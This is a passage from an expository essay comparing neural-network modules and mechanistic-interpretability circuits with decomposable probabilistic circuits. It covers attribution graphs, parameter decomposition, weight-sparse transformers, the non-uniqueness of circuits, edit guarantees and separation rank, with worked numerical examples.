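| Sparse competition | 57.8% | 0.65 nats | 11.0 points |

Both methods reduced accuracy by about one percentage point on one dataset, and neither reduced it on a second. Rossigneux and Haroun write that the clusterability penalty damages accuracy, but in their figures it does no more damage than their own method.

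Sparse competition made the choice of module far more informative about the class. Related classes, such as breeds of dog, often shared a module. But removing a module was hardly more selective than in an ordinary network, with a gap of 11.0 points against 10.6. The clusterability penalty produced the largest gap, but it assigned classes to modules very unevenly. In the next layer, removing a module was more selective with sparse competition, with a gap of 18.2 points against 6.8 for ordinary training. A strong association between modules and classes therefore did not reliably mean that the classes depended on their own modules.

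The loss of accuracy from sparse competition also depended on the layer and the number of modules. In the first fully connected layer, accuracy fell from 58.8% to 57.2%, but in later layers it did not fall. Rossigneux and Haroun suggest that the early features are still too general for one module to work without the others. With 16 modules in the second layer instead of four, accuracy was 56.8%. In two more modern architectures, the effect ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 0.8. Most of these experiments modularised a single layer and none modularised more than three, so they do not show how modularising a whole network would affect accuracy.

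## Circuits recovered by mechanistic interpretability

A neural circuit is meant to show how a network performs a task, not just which module the task depends on. It specifies which components take part, how they connect and what each one computes.

Most recent work on neural circuits studies Transformers. A Transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer reads from this list and adds its output to it. The MLP layers are fully connected layers that work on one token at a time. The attention layers move information between tokens, and each contains several attention heads.

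An attention head computes a query at the current token and compares it with the key of each token so far. Tokens whose keys match the query better get more attention weight. The head then uses these weights to compute a weighted sum of another set of numbers, the tokens' values. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, explain that queries and keys determine where information comes from, while values determine what information moves. Some methods can explain only what information a head moves, not where that information comes from.

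### How researchers find and test a neural circuit

In a well-known early example from 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues identified a circuit of attention heads in GPT-2 small, an early language model. The circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, "Mary".

1. Choose a behaviour, a set of inputs that call for it, and a number that measures it, such as how strongly the model prefers "Mary" to "John".
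2. Choose the units, for example attention heads, neurons or features.
3. Change one unit's activity and run the model again. Ablation sets the activity to zero or to its average over many texts. Patching replaces it with the activity from a different input, such as the same sentence with the names exchanged.
4. Keep the units that affect the measured number.
5. Test whether these units account for the behaviour, and work out what each one computes.

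Kowalska and Kwaśnicka distinguish interventions like these from methods that only observe a network. Observational methods, such as the retrieval tests for subspaces, cannot on their own show that the model uses a unit.

A circuit should be faithful, complete and minimal. It is faithful if it behaves like the full model when researchers ablate everything else. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, measure this by the circuit error, the share of inputs on which the circuit S and the full model g give different answers:

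error = 1 − (1/n) Σₓ [S(x) = g(x)]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the bracket is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they differ. If the outputs are probabilities, researchers can instead use the KL divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same.

A circuit is complete if it includes everything the model uses for the behaviour. Under a strict test, the circuit and the full model must still behave alike after any set of units is removed from both. A circuit is minimal if each of its units affects the behaviour, at least after some of the others are removed.

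For example, suppose a model gives the right answer if neuron a or neuron b is active, and both are active on every test input. The circuit {a} is faithful, because a is enough, and it is minimal. It is not complete, because removing a breaks the circuit while the full model still works through b. The circuit {a, b} is faithful and complete. It is also minimal, because b matters once a is removed, even though removing b alone has no effect. A circuit of 30 units has more than a billion subsets, so researchers can test only some of them.

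In 2023, Conmy and colleagues automated part of the search for circuits with ACDC, an algorithm that removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output too much. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) points out that ACDC's units are very coarse, such as entire attention heads. A head can have many unrelated roles, so a circuit made of heads may be correct but hard to interpret. Smaller units such as neurons are often polysemantic. Current methods therefore try to find better units before they look for circuits.

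### Attribution graphs on a replacement model

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) replaced a language model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, a network trained to reproduce those layers' outputs while keeping only a few of its features active at a time. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Many of the features correspond to concepts people can name.

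The largest transcoder for an 18-layer model had 10 million features. The replacement model, which used this transcoder in place of the MLP layers, predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard, since it only used tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, but the replacement is still clearly a different model.

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the replacement model by adding the transcoder's errors on that prompt back in as constants and fixing the attention weights at their values in the original model. The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original. The construction guarantees this match, so it is not evidence that the two models compute the output in the same way.

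With the attention weights fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is linear. A source feature s with activation aₛ contributes

A(s → t) = aₛ w(s → t)

to the input of a target feature t, where w is the total weight of the direct paths between them. For example, an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 contribute 1. If other features contribute 0.7 and −0.4 and the errors contribute 0.2, the target's total input is 1.5. The attribution graph shows these contributions as edges from the prompt to the output.

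One prompt was "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completed with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, one each for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". On each path, features for the word activate features that promote its first letter, and these promote "DAG". The word "National" has almost no effect in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects the attention weights, which are fixed in the graph.

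The graph therefore shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. It also does not explain the errors, which have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. Pruning leaves out more of the computation. A full graph can have millions of edges, and pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes while reducing the explained behaviour by 20%. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges may remain.

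There is some evidence that the graphs reflect the original model. When Ameisen and colleagues strengthened or weakened a feature in the original model, the effects on other features and on the output generally agreed with the graph. But each graph applies to only one prompt. The replacement model's weights also connect features across all prompts, and these connections are harder to interpret because many interfere with one another.

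Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) extended the method to popular open-weight models and describes the graphs as "(partially)" revealing a model's steps. In 2025, Kamath and colleagues worked on the missing attention weights by tracing interactions between queries and keys. According to Gao and colleagues, this was progress, but it usually does not give simple circuits, because the attention is spread over many heads.

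### Decomposing the parameters

Parameter decomposition divides up the original network's weights, so it does not need a replacement model. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ

Each piece measures the activations along one direction, V_c, and writes the result along another, U_c. A matrix can be split in this way in many ways. Take the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). One split is

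2 (1, 1)(1, 1)ᵀ + (1, −1)(1, −1)ᵀ

and another is

(3, 1)(1, 0)ᵀ + (1, 3)(0, 1)ᵀ

For the input (1, −1), the first piece of the first split contributes nothing, so we can ablate it. Both pieces of the second split contribute. The first split needs only one piece per input if all inputs are multiples of (1, 1) or (1, −1), and the second needs only one if they are all multiples of (1, 0) or (0, 1). Parameter decomposition looks for the split that needs the fewest pieces on the inputs the network receives.

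Bushnaq and colleagues use a small auxiliary network to predict each piece's causal importance g, between 0 and 1, for each input. During training, they multiply each piece by a random number between g and 1 and require the output to stay close to the original. A piece with importance 1 stays as it is, and one with importance 0 may shrink by any amount. A penalty pushes the importances towards zero. They recovered the known mechanisms of several toy models with this method but did not apply it to a language model.

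Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, did so with a four-layer model of 67 million parameters. They also made the test harder by searching for the most damaging combination of reductions, in addition to using random ones, and trained the decomposition to withstand it. They split 24 weight matrices into 38,912 pieces, of which 9,972 were in use. On average, about 205 of these were important at any one token.

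The table shows how well the pieces reproduce the model's predictions. The last column gives the share of its training compute the original model had used when it first reached the same loss.

| Version of the model | Prediction loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant pieces randomly reduced | 2.84 | 26.9% |
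| Only pieces with importance above zero | 2.94 | 11.8% |

An increase in loss from 2.71 to 2.94 may look small, but the original model was already that good after about an eighth of its training. The pieces marked as important therefore leave out much of what the model learned later. (Gao and colleagues had earlier reported a figure of 10% for replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with sparse features, so this is a good result for a decomposition of nearly the whole model.)

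The method also works on attention. In one layer, a single query piece and a single key piece together direct attention to recent tokens across several heads. Removing the query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, and no other query piece had a comparable effect. Someone who looked at each head separately could miss this shared function.

Braun and colleagues also looked for circuits made of these pieces. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They searched for a small set of pieces that predicts "her" and found six, which form two paths. One carries information about the princess's gender to the next token, and the other responds to "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely. Run alone, the six pieces give "her" a probability of 0.895. They also predict "her" after "The lady lost".

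The six pieces fail the harder test. When the search could weaken the other pieces in the most damaging combination, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. The six pieces can produce the answer, but they don't suppress other paths in the model that would lead to different words. Braun and colleagues then searched for a set that could withstand such reductions, and found one with 150 pieces. With these held at full strength, the probability under the most damaging combination was 0.443.

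The six-piece circuit is partly right, since removing just one of its attention pieces from the full model changes the top prediction to "his". But it is far from complete, and Braun and colleagues argue that the same is probably true of many published circuits, because researchers usually don't test them adversarially. Nobody has fully explained the 150-piece circuit. Each of its edges also reduces a nonlinear interaction between two pieces to one number that holds only for that prompt.

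It is debatable whether a circuit should have to withstand the worst possible reductions, because nothing in normal use weakens a model's weights in a carefully chosen combination. Braun and colleagues agree that complete robustness may not be desirable, and their own decomposition isn't completely robust. After 20 steps of searching for damaging reductions, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83, and after 160 steps it was 25.3. The size of a circuit therefore depends partly on how thoroughly researchers search for reductions that damage it.

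### Transformers with mostly zero weights

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained new Transformers that are easier to separate into parts. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the others to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero, so each neuron has few connections.

Gao and colleagues trained sparse Transformers to predict Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. A node is a neuron or a single channel through which a layer reads or writes. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of nodes, or circuit, that reaches a loss of 0.15 while every other node stays fixed at its average activity. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense Transformer with the same overall prediction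 loss. Removing only the circuit's nodes from a sparse model severely impaired it on the task.

The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first layer, one neuron responds to both single and double opening quotation marks, while another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as a key to locate the mark, and the second neuron's signal as a value to copy the mark's type to the end of the string.

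This circuit is small and readable, but it would break the decomposability rule for product nodes in a probabilistic circuit. The attention head multiplies an attention weight by a value, and both depend on the same quotation mark, so their scopes overlap. Sparsity limits how many connections a node has, but two connected nodes can still depend on the same variables.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding tokens to estimate how deeply the list is nested, and a second head applies a threshold. The average shrinks as it covers more tokens, so Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would close long nested lists incorrectly. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in a comment before the list also caused errors in the sparse model, as expected from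 the circuit. These tests are convincing because the researchers had not used these kinds of input to find the circuit.

Gao and colleagues explain what these nodes do in one task, but not everything the nodes do in the model. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine. The six main channels of the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and components the researchers left out of their description add another 1,217. In circuits for harder tasks, many nodes still take part in several computations.

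Gao and colleagues interpreted only three circuits by hand. They chose ones that looked simple, and each took about a day. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, so they do not expect anyone to build a leading model this way.

Gao and colleagues therefore tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one, by training it together with maps that translate between the two models' activations. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to produce a single mark after a double one. A similar experiment on colons had a weaker effect, and they call these results preliminary.

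*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be explained one by one, which is not true of dense models. But one weight can belong to many circuits and contribute something different to each, so explaining individual weights does not by itself divide the model into separate parts.

### Groups of heads that are active together

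Circuits would be easier to find if researchers could group units by their activity without choosing a behaviour first. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, tested whether such groups are real circuits. For each of 2,000 texts, Xu recorded every head's largest attention weight, which shows how sharply the head focuses on one token. Xu counted a head as active if this weight was above the head's median, then estimated which heads tended to be active together, given the activity of all the others, and clustered them.

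Xu then ran a "closure test", setting the outputs of one cluster to zero and comparing the damage with that from zeroing five random groups of the same size. The table shows the average changes in prediction loss, where a positive number means worse predictions.

| Model and text | Heads removed | Change for the cluster | Change for random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, artificial sequences | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 |
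| Pythia 1B, artificial sequences | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 |
| OLMo 1B, natural text | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 |
| Pythia 1B, natural text | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 |
| OLMoE, natural text | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 |

OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLP parts. Clustering its heads on natural text found no structure at first. Xu then sorted the texts by which MLP parts they used, and one set of 637 texts gave clusters that matched known types of head more closely than in any of ten random divisions of the texts. Yet removing the chosen cluster improved the model's predictions on these texts, and improved them even more on the other texts. A clear statistical pattern among the heads therefore did not guarantee that the model needed them.

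Xu counts the four tests on the other two models as passes, one of them weak, but the evidence is uneven. The clearest case is OLMo 1B on natural text, where accuracy fell from 27.8% to 10.4%. On artificial sequences, the same model was right only 1% of the time before ablation, so we can learn little from that test about how the model does the task.

For Pythia 1B on natural text, Xu relies mainly on the logit of the correct token, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. It fell by 3.00, far more than for random heads. However, the probabilities depend only on differences between logits:

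loss = log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) − z_correct

Since the loss rose by only 0.05, the first term must have fallen by 2.95 on average, so the scores of the competing tokens fell almost as much. Xu takes the small change in loss as a sign that later layers partly compensate for the missing heads. The drop in accuracy from 27.9% to 21.1% is better evidence that these heads matter.

Xu also used known types of head to help choose the number of clusters and the cluster to test. Setting outputs to zero is a crude intervention because the model never learned to work without those heads. Xu notes that a gentler ablation might even reverse the difference between OLMoE and the other models.

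A clear attention pattern can be just as misleading. Early in the training of Pythia 1B, some heads already focused strongly on the previous token, but removing them did no harm. In OLMo 1B, removing the heads that would later focus on the first token of a text reduced accuracy much more than removing random heads did, before those heads had developed that focus.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

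More than one circuit may pass the same intervention test. Méloux and colleagues investigated this in networks small enough to check exhaustively. One network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It had learned XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. The researchers ran every possible circuit in this network by itself, and 85 had a circuit error of zero.

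Méloux and colleagues then looked for the logic gate that each neuron in these circuits might compute. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 for the input 00, 1 for 01 and 10, and 2 for 11. If we read any activation above 0.5 as true, the neuron computes OR. If we read only activations above 1.5 as true, it computes AND. They required each reading to fit the gates before and after it, but the 85 circuits still had about 536 consistent readings on average, or 45,543 in total.

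The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm for XOR and looking for neurons that carry its intermediate results. Several algorithms compute XOR, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". To test a match, they replaced an intermediate result with the one from another input, both in the algorithm and in the network, and checked that the two outputs still agreed. They tried two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches in the same network, with at least one for each algorithm, so the test did not determine which algorithm the network computes.

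The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Some of this variety comes from weak criteria. A circuit error of zero shows only that a circuit is faithful. In the earlier example with neurons a and b, the circuits {a}, {b} and {a, b} all have zero error, but only {a, b} is complete. Testing for completeness and minimality would probably eliminate many of the 85 circuits. But it would not settle whether a neuron computes AND or OR, and Méloux and colleagues report that preferring the sparsest circuits still left more than one explanation.

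The parity distribution over four bits also had several exact probabilistic circuits, but those were different models of the same distribution, and each specifies which products it computes. In Méloux and colleagues' experiments, the explanations conflict even though they describe the same network, whose weights are all fixed and known.

### Whether the explanation has to be unique

These networks may be too small to be representative. A large model has to perform many tasks with the same neurons, which may allow fewer alternative explanations. This idea has some support, since training a small network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. But making the networks larger increased the number. Méloux and colleagues accept that large models may differ, but say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in them has to show why.

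A related hope, known as the universality hypothesis, is that similar networks trained on similar data develop similar circuits. Sawant and Krejčí write that without this assumption, the effort to understand language models would be practically doomed. This seems too strong, because a correct circuit for one widely used model would be valuable even if no other model had it. Universality would also not solve the uniqueness problem, since several explanations could fit a shared mechanism equally well.

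Another reply is to make the criteria stricter. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of a network's states and to justify every component it leaves out. The adversarial test of Braun and colleagues moves toward this. They also found that the decomposition used about the same number of pieces when it was allowed between half and four times as many. That number therefore seems to depend on the model rather than the researchers' settings, although this does not prove that the pieces themselves are the same each time. Stricter criteria also make explanations larger. The circuit for "her", for example, grew from six pieces to 150.

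The pragmatic reply is that an explanation need not be unique if it helps people predict or control the model. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Similarly, the bracket circuit was useful because it predicted errors on long lists, whether or not another circuit would have predicted them too.

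I find this reply convincing if the purpose is stated in advance. The six pieces for "her" are good enough to predict the answer for "lady", but they would mislead someone who wanted to know which other parts of the model can safely be changed. Two explanations may also agree on every input researchers have tested but disagree on a new one. At most one of their predictions is then right, so the choice between them matters.

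## What each decomposition guarantees, and what the guarantee costs

When a product node in a probabilistic circuit separates {A, B} from {C, D}, the split holds for every input because it is part of the model's definition. An explanation of a neural network, by contrast, could be refuted by a new input. But the split specifies only which variables each part receives, whereas researchers who look for modules or circuits in neural networks want to know what each part does.

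| | Probabilistic circuit | Modules and neural circuits |
|---|---|---|
| What is divided | The input variables, at each product node | The computation, into weights, neurons, subspaces or features |
| Basis of the claim | A theorem about the graph | Usually a measurement |
| Inputs covered | All | Usually a test set |
| Reuse of parts | Allowed, except between two children of one product | Allowed |

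Two children of a product node can't both use the same node below them, since its variables would then be in both scopes. Two children of a sum node can share one, because they are alternatives. Neural circuits have no such restriction, so removing one may damage others that share its components. For example, the main components of Gao and colleagues' quotation-mark circuit have most of their connections outside it.

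The word "usually" in the table allows for an exception. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved that certain neural circuits match the full network throughout a continuous region of inputs. Let f_G be the full network and f_C the neural circuit, with every other component fixed at a constant. They require

‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ

for every input z within a small distance of some chosen images. To check this, they attach a copy of the circuit to the full network so that both receive the same input. A verifier, which is a program that proves properties of networks, then tries to show that the two outputs never differ by more than δ.

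They tested this on small image classifiers for four datasets. Neural circuits found in the usual way, by comparing outputs on sampled inputs, satisfied the condition in only 9.5% to 46.5% of cases. Circuits found with the verifier always satisfied it and were only slightly larger. For handwritten digits, they had about 16 neurons instead of 13. But the search took 3 to 50 minutes per circuit, compared with less than a second for sampling, and current verifiers cannot handle leading models.

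Such a proof also does not solve the uniqueness problem. In an example from Hadad and colleagues, a small logical network always outputs its second input, x₂. One component computes x₂ directly. Two others compute x₁ and x₁ XOR x₂, and combining these with XOR also gives x₂. Both circuits are correct on every input, and neither contains a part we could remove.

### Disjoint inputs and separate functions

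A network can have separate functions without any disjoint scopes. Suppose a network has inputs u and v and two hidden neurons without a nonlinearity:

h₁ = u + v and h₂ = u − v

Its outputs are h₁ + h₂ = 2u and h₁ − h₂ = 2v. Both hidden neurons depend on both inputs, but the network performs two unrelated tasks. Removing the direction (1, 1) from the activation space makes the first output zero and leaves the second unchanged. The subspaces that Saha and colleagues separated in larger networks share neurons in the same way.

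A decomposable circuit, in turn, may have no part with a job that anyone could name. This is easy to believe of a circuit whose splits came from a random number generator, but it is also true of most versions of the rain model. Give both products weight 0.5, and let the first and second products have

P(X=1) = 0.5 ± s/2 and P(Y=1) = 0.5 ± t/2

with the plus signs for the first product. Any s and t between 0.64 and 1 with st = 0.64 give exactly the same four joint probabilities. With s = 1, the first product applies exactly when it rains. With t = 1, it applies exactly when the train is late. The original model has s = t = 0.8, and there are infinitely many others in between. "Bad morning" is a convenient label for all of them, but nothing in the distribution favours one over another.

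### What an edit cannot change

Disjoint scopes give a guarantee that measured modules lack. In a smooth and decomposable circuit where every node is a normalised distribution (its values add up to 1), replacing a node with any other normalised distribution over the same scope does not change the joint distribution of the variables outside that scope.

To prove this, we compute the marginal of the variables outside S by summing over all values of the variables in S. As Peharz showed for marginals in general, the summation moves down through the sum and product nodes. At N, the summation covers N's whole scope and gives 1. It also gives 1 at N′, and the replacement changes no other node, so the root returns the same value as before for every assignment to the variables outside S.

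In the rain model, we can change the second product's P(Y=1) from 0.1 to 0.6, so that trains are often late on good mornings too.

| Morning | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rain, late train | 0.41 | 0.435 |
| Rain, train on time | 0.09 | 0.065 |
| Dry, late train | 0.09 | 0.315 |
| Dry, train on time | 0.41 | 0.185 |

The probability of rain is still 0.435 + 0.065 = 0.5, but the probability of a late train rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the probability of rain given a late train falls from 0.41 / 0.5 = 0.82 to 0.435 / 0.75 = 0.58. The theorem allows the second change because that probability depends on the train, which is inside the edited scope. If the model also contained the wind, the probability of wind given rain could not change, since neither variable is in that scope.

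The proof requires decomposability. Suppose a product node multiplies the original joint table for rain and lateness by a second distribution g(Y), and we rescale the result to sum to 1. If g gives both values probability 0.5, the probability of rain is 0.5. If we change g(1) to 0.9, the probability of rain rises to 0.378 / 0.5, or about 0.76, although we only edited a distribution over lateness.

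The guarantee is strongest near the bottom of the graph, where scopes are small. It rules out nothing at the root, because the root's scope includes every variable. For example, changing the root's weights to 0.7 and 0.3 raises the probability of rain to 0.66.

A deterministic circuit gives more protection. In the deterministic rain model, the second branch applies only on dry mornings. If we raise its probability of a late train from 0.18 to 0.6, the probability of a late train given rain stays at 0.82. The edit in the original model raised it to 0.435 / 0.5 = 0.87, because some rainy mornings in that model come from the second branch.

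### How large the change can be

We can also calculate how much an edit changes everything else. Let s be the values of the variables in S and r the values of the rest. Decomposability and smoothness let us write the whole model as

p(s, r) = N(s) D(r) + R(s, r)

where D and R do not depend on N. Replacing N with N′ therefore changes the joint probability by [N′(s) − N(s)] D(r). In the example, D is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for rain, and the edit raised N(Y=1) by 0.5, so the probability of rain and a late train rose by 0.025.

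The values of D add up to the node's top-down probability, a term used in *Sparse Probabilistic Circuits via Pruning and Growing* (Dang, Liu and Van den Broeck, 2022). This is the chance of visiting the node when we draw a sample by starting at the root, choosing one child of each sum node according to its weights, and following every child of each product node. If sampling visits a node 1% of the time, replacing it cannot change the probability of any event by more than one percentage point.

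Dang and colleagues use a related quantity, called flow, to decide which edges to remove from a circuit. The flow of an edge for an observation x is the probability that sampling used that edge, given that it produced x. If the flows of the removed edges add up to F < 1, the log-likelihood of x falls by at most −log(1 − F), which is about 0.01 nats for F = 0.01.

An edge's weight is a less reliable guide to the effect of removing it. In one example, removing an edge with weight 0.1 lowers the probability of an observation from 0.120 to 0.114, while removing an edge with weight 0.2 raises it to 0.147. The method removed up to 80% of the weights in a large image model with little loss of likelihood.

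*A Compositional Theory of Curvature in Probabilistic Circuits* (2026) equivalently defines a node's flow as the sensitivity of the root's log-likelihood to the logarithm of the node's value. The root's value is linear in the node's value, so its derivative with respect to the node's value gives the exact effect of a change of any size, whereas in a neural network a derivative is reliable only for small changes.

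### Side effects in neural networks

In a fully connected network, every neuron has a path to every output, so the graph doesn't rule out any side effects of an edit. A Transformer language model does rule out one kind of side effect, because attention only reaches back to earlier tokens. Changing an activation at the tenth token cannot affect the predictions made at the first nine. But most edits change the weights, which the model uses at every token, so this guarantee doesn't cover them.

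*CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) describes the result of editing facts in a language model as

F′ = F + ΔF + R(ΔF)

Here F is the original set of facts, ΔF is the intended change, and R(ΔF) is the unintended ripple effect. Some ripples affect other facts about the same person or thing. Others affect facts whose internal representations happen to overlap with that of the edited fact, and tests that check only related entities often miss these.

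Researchers have to test the edited model to find these effects. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) generated 352,961 questions at different distances in meaning from 584 biology topics, and tested eight methods for making a model forget those topics. All eight also damaged the model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects, and the damage decreased with distance from the target. The pattern was nearly the same in four models, so it seems to depend mainly on the forgetting method.

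*Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) checks for side effects by testing whether the model can still produce the edited words where they are appropriate, how much its predictions change on random text, and how well it performs on general benchmarks. It also applies 100 edits one after another, in three different orders, to see whether the damage accumulates. For a probabilistic circuit, we can tell from the scopes, without testing, that the joint distribution of the variables outside all the edited scopes is exactly the same after 100 edits.

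The theorem's guarantee has limits. Many useful questions are about how variables relate, and the rain example shows that these relations can change a lot when we edit one of the variables. The theorem also doesn't show that the edit was a good idea, and it helps only if the variables are things we want to protect. In an image model, for example, a guarantee about all pixels outside a small patch doesn't protect the model's knowledge of cats unless "cat" is also a variable.

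### Separation rank

The guarantee limits what a circuit of a given size can represent. Peharz writes that probabilistic circuits gain tractability from constraints on their structure. The circuits can still approximate any distribution, but some distributions that another kind of model can describe compactly need an exponentially large circuit.

Separation rank measures one thing the guarantee requires. For a division of the variables into two blocks, it is the smallest number of products that sum to the distribution, where each product multiplies a function of one block by a function of the other. If the variables have finitely many values, the separation rank is the matrix rank of the joint probability table, with a row for each assignment to the first block and a column for each assignment to the second. The rain model has rank 2 because its table's determinant, 0.41² − 0.09² = 0.16,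 is not zero.

If 16 fair coins are tossed and each result is copied, the joint probability table of originals against copies has 2¹⁶ = 65,536 rows and as many columns. Only the diagonal entries are nonzero, so the table's rank is 65,536. A circuit whose vtree puts each coin next to its copy can represent this distribution with 16 sum nodes, each with two children, because multiplying out the 16 sums gives all 65,536 terms. If the vtree instead separates the originals from the copies at the root, each product there adds at most 1 to the rank, so the circuit needs 65,536 products.

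Beylkin and Mohlenkamp introduced separation rank in 2002 for numerical work on functions of many variables. *Inductive Bias of Deep Convolutional Networks through Pooling Geometry* (Cohen and Shashua, 2016) used it to study networks that alternate weighted sums with products over fixed groups of image patches. These networks resemble structured-decomposable circuits, although their weights may be negative.

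Suppose such a network divides an image into 1,024 patches and first multiplies them in two-by-two squares. If we colour the patches like a chessboard, every two-by-two square contains both colours. Cohen and Shashua prove that the rank between the two colours can reach at least 2²⁵⁶, even with two channels at the lowest levels. The rank between the top and bottom halves cannot exceed the number of channels in the last hidden layer. Grouping neighbouring patches first suits photographs, in which nearby pixels are the most strongly related. A designer who expects symmetrical images can instead group each patch with its mirror image.

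Zhao and colleagues applied the idea to language and found that, for some divisions that fit the vtree, a circuit's rank limit is about as high as a Transformer's. Their proof gives only an upper limit, but the coin example shows that a circuit can reach very high ranks when the division splits the pairs at the bottom of its vtree.

A high rank does not by itself mean strong dependence. If the covariance of rain and lateness were 0.0001 instead of 0.16, the rank would still be 2, but the variables would be almost independent. Separation rank is therefore most useful for proving that a small circuit cannot represent a certain distribution exactly, and less useful for predicting how well the circuit will approximate real data.

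### The cost of a fixed vtree

Zhao and colleagues ran copied-token experiments on two datasets, one with sequences of the form a, a, b, b and the other with sequences whose second half repeats the first. The loss per token was about 3.15 with a matching vtree, 6.29 with a mismatched one and 3.02 for a Transformer.

These numbers make sense if the sequences have 32 tokens and the vocabulary has 512. After the first token, 15 of the remaining 31 are random, and predicting each of them costs ln 512 = 6.24 nats. The other 16 are copies, which a perfect model predicts at no cost. The average is then 15 × 6.24 / 31 = 3.02, exactly the Transformer's loss. The mismatched circuits did about as badly as random guessing. (Zhao and colleagues write that they counted only the second half of the repeating sequences, but perfect copying would then give a loss of zero, so the reported figures seem to cover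 the whole sequence.)

The mismatched circuits failed because they could not carry enough information between the two halves of a repeating sequence. Each token in this vocabulary carries 9 bits, so the halves share 16 × 9 = 144 bits. A vtree that separates the halves at the root must pass all of this through one latent variable, which can carry only 10 bits even with 1,024 states. A vtree that pairs each token with its copy needs to carry only 9 bits at a time.

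A Transformer avoids the problem because its attention weights depend on the input, so it can attend to the previous token in one sequence and to the token 16 positions back in another. To test how much this flexibility matters, Zhao and colleagues also trained Transformers whose attention could only follow a fixed tree. The training data mixed both kinds of sequence. A second test used the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text.

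| Attention | Loss on copied tokens | Loss on Penn Treebank |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 3.077 ± 0.057 | 3.818 ± 0.008 |
| Fixed tree for nearby tokens | 3.312 ± 0.461 | 3.827 ± 0.007 |
| Fixed tree for distant tokens | 3.154 ± 0.016 | 3.871 ± 0.006 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that a fixed structure hurts performance in any kind of model, but this table only weakly supports that. On the copied tokens, the tree for nearby tokens had a higher average loss, but the spread of 0.461 is larger than the difference. On real English, the two trees raised the loss by only 0.009 and 0.053 nats. This raises perplexity, the standard measure of how uncertain a language model is about the next token, by about 1% and 5%. These models were also much more flexible than probabilistic circuits, since attention could still vary with the input wherever the tree allowed it.

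### Mixing several vtrees

One way to reduce the rigidity is to keep ordinary decomposability but let a sum node at the root combine circuits with different vtrees.

Zhao and colleagues prove that this can make an enormous difference. Let A(y) and B(y) be two distributions that each have a small structured-decomposable circuit, but have no vtree that gives small circuits for both. Add a variable s that selects between them:

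F(y, s) = [s = 1] A(y) + [s = 0] B(y)

Here s might indicate whether a text is English prose or program code. This formula is a small decomposable circuit. F has no small structured-decomposable circuit, because setting s to 1 and then to 0 in such a circuit would give small circuits for A and B with the same vtree. The sum node lets the model use different groupings for different inputs, which is a limited form of what attention does.

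The practical gains were much smaller. The table compares three models: the best circuit with one vtree, a mixture of circuits that Zhao and colleagues first trained separately, and the same kind of mixture trained all at once. UD-ATIS is a small collection of English sentences.

| Data | Best single vtree | Mixture, trained separately first | Mixture, trained at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied tokens | 6.219 | 5.431 | 6.117 |
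| UD-ATIS | 6.975 | 6.779 | 6.755 |
| Penn Treebank | 6.527 | 6.527 | 6.531 |

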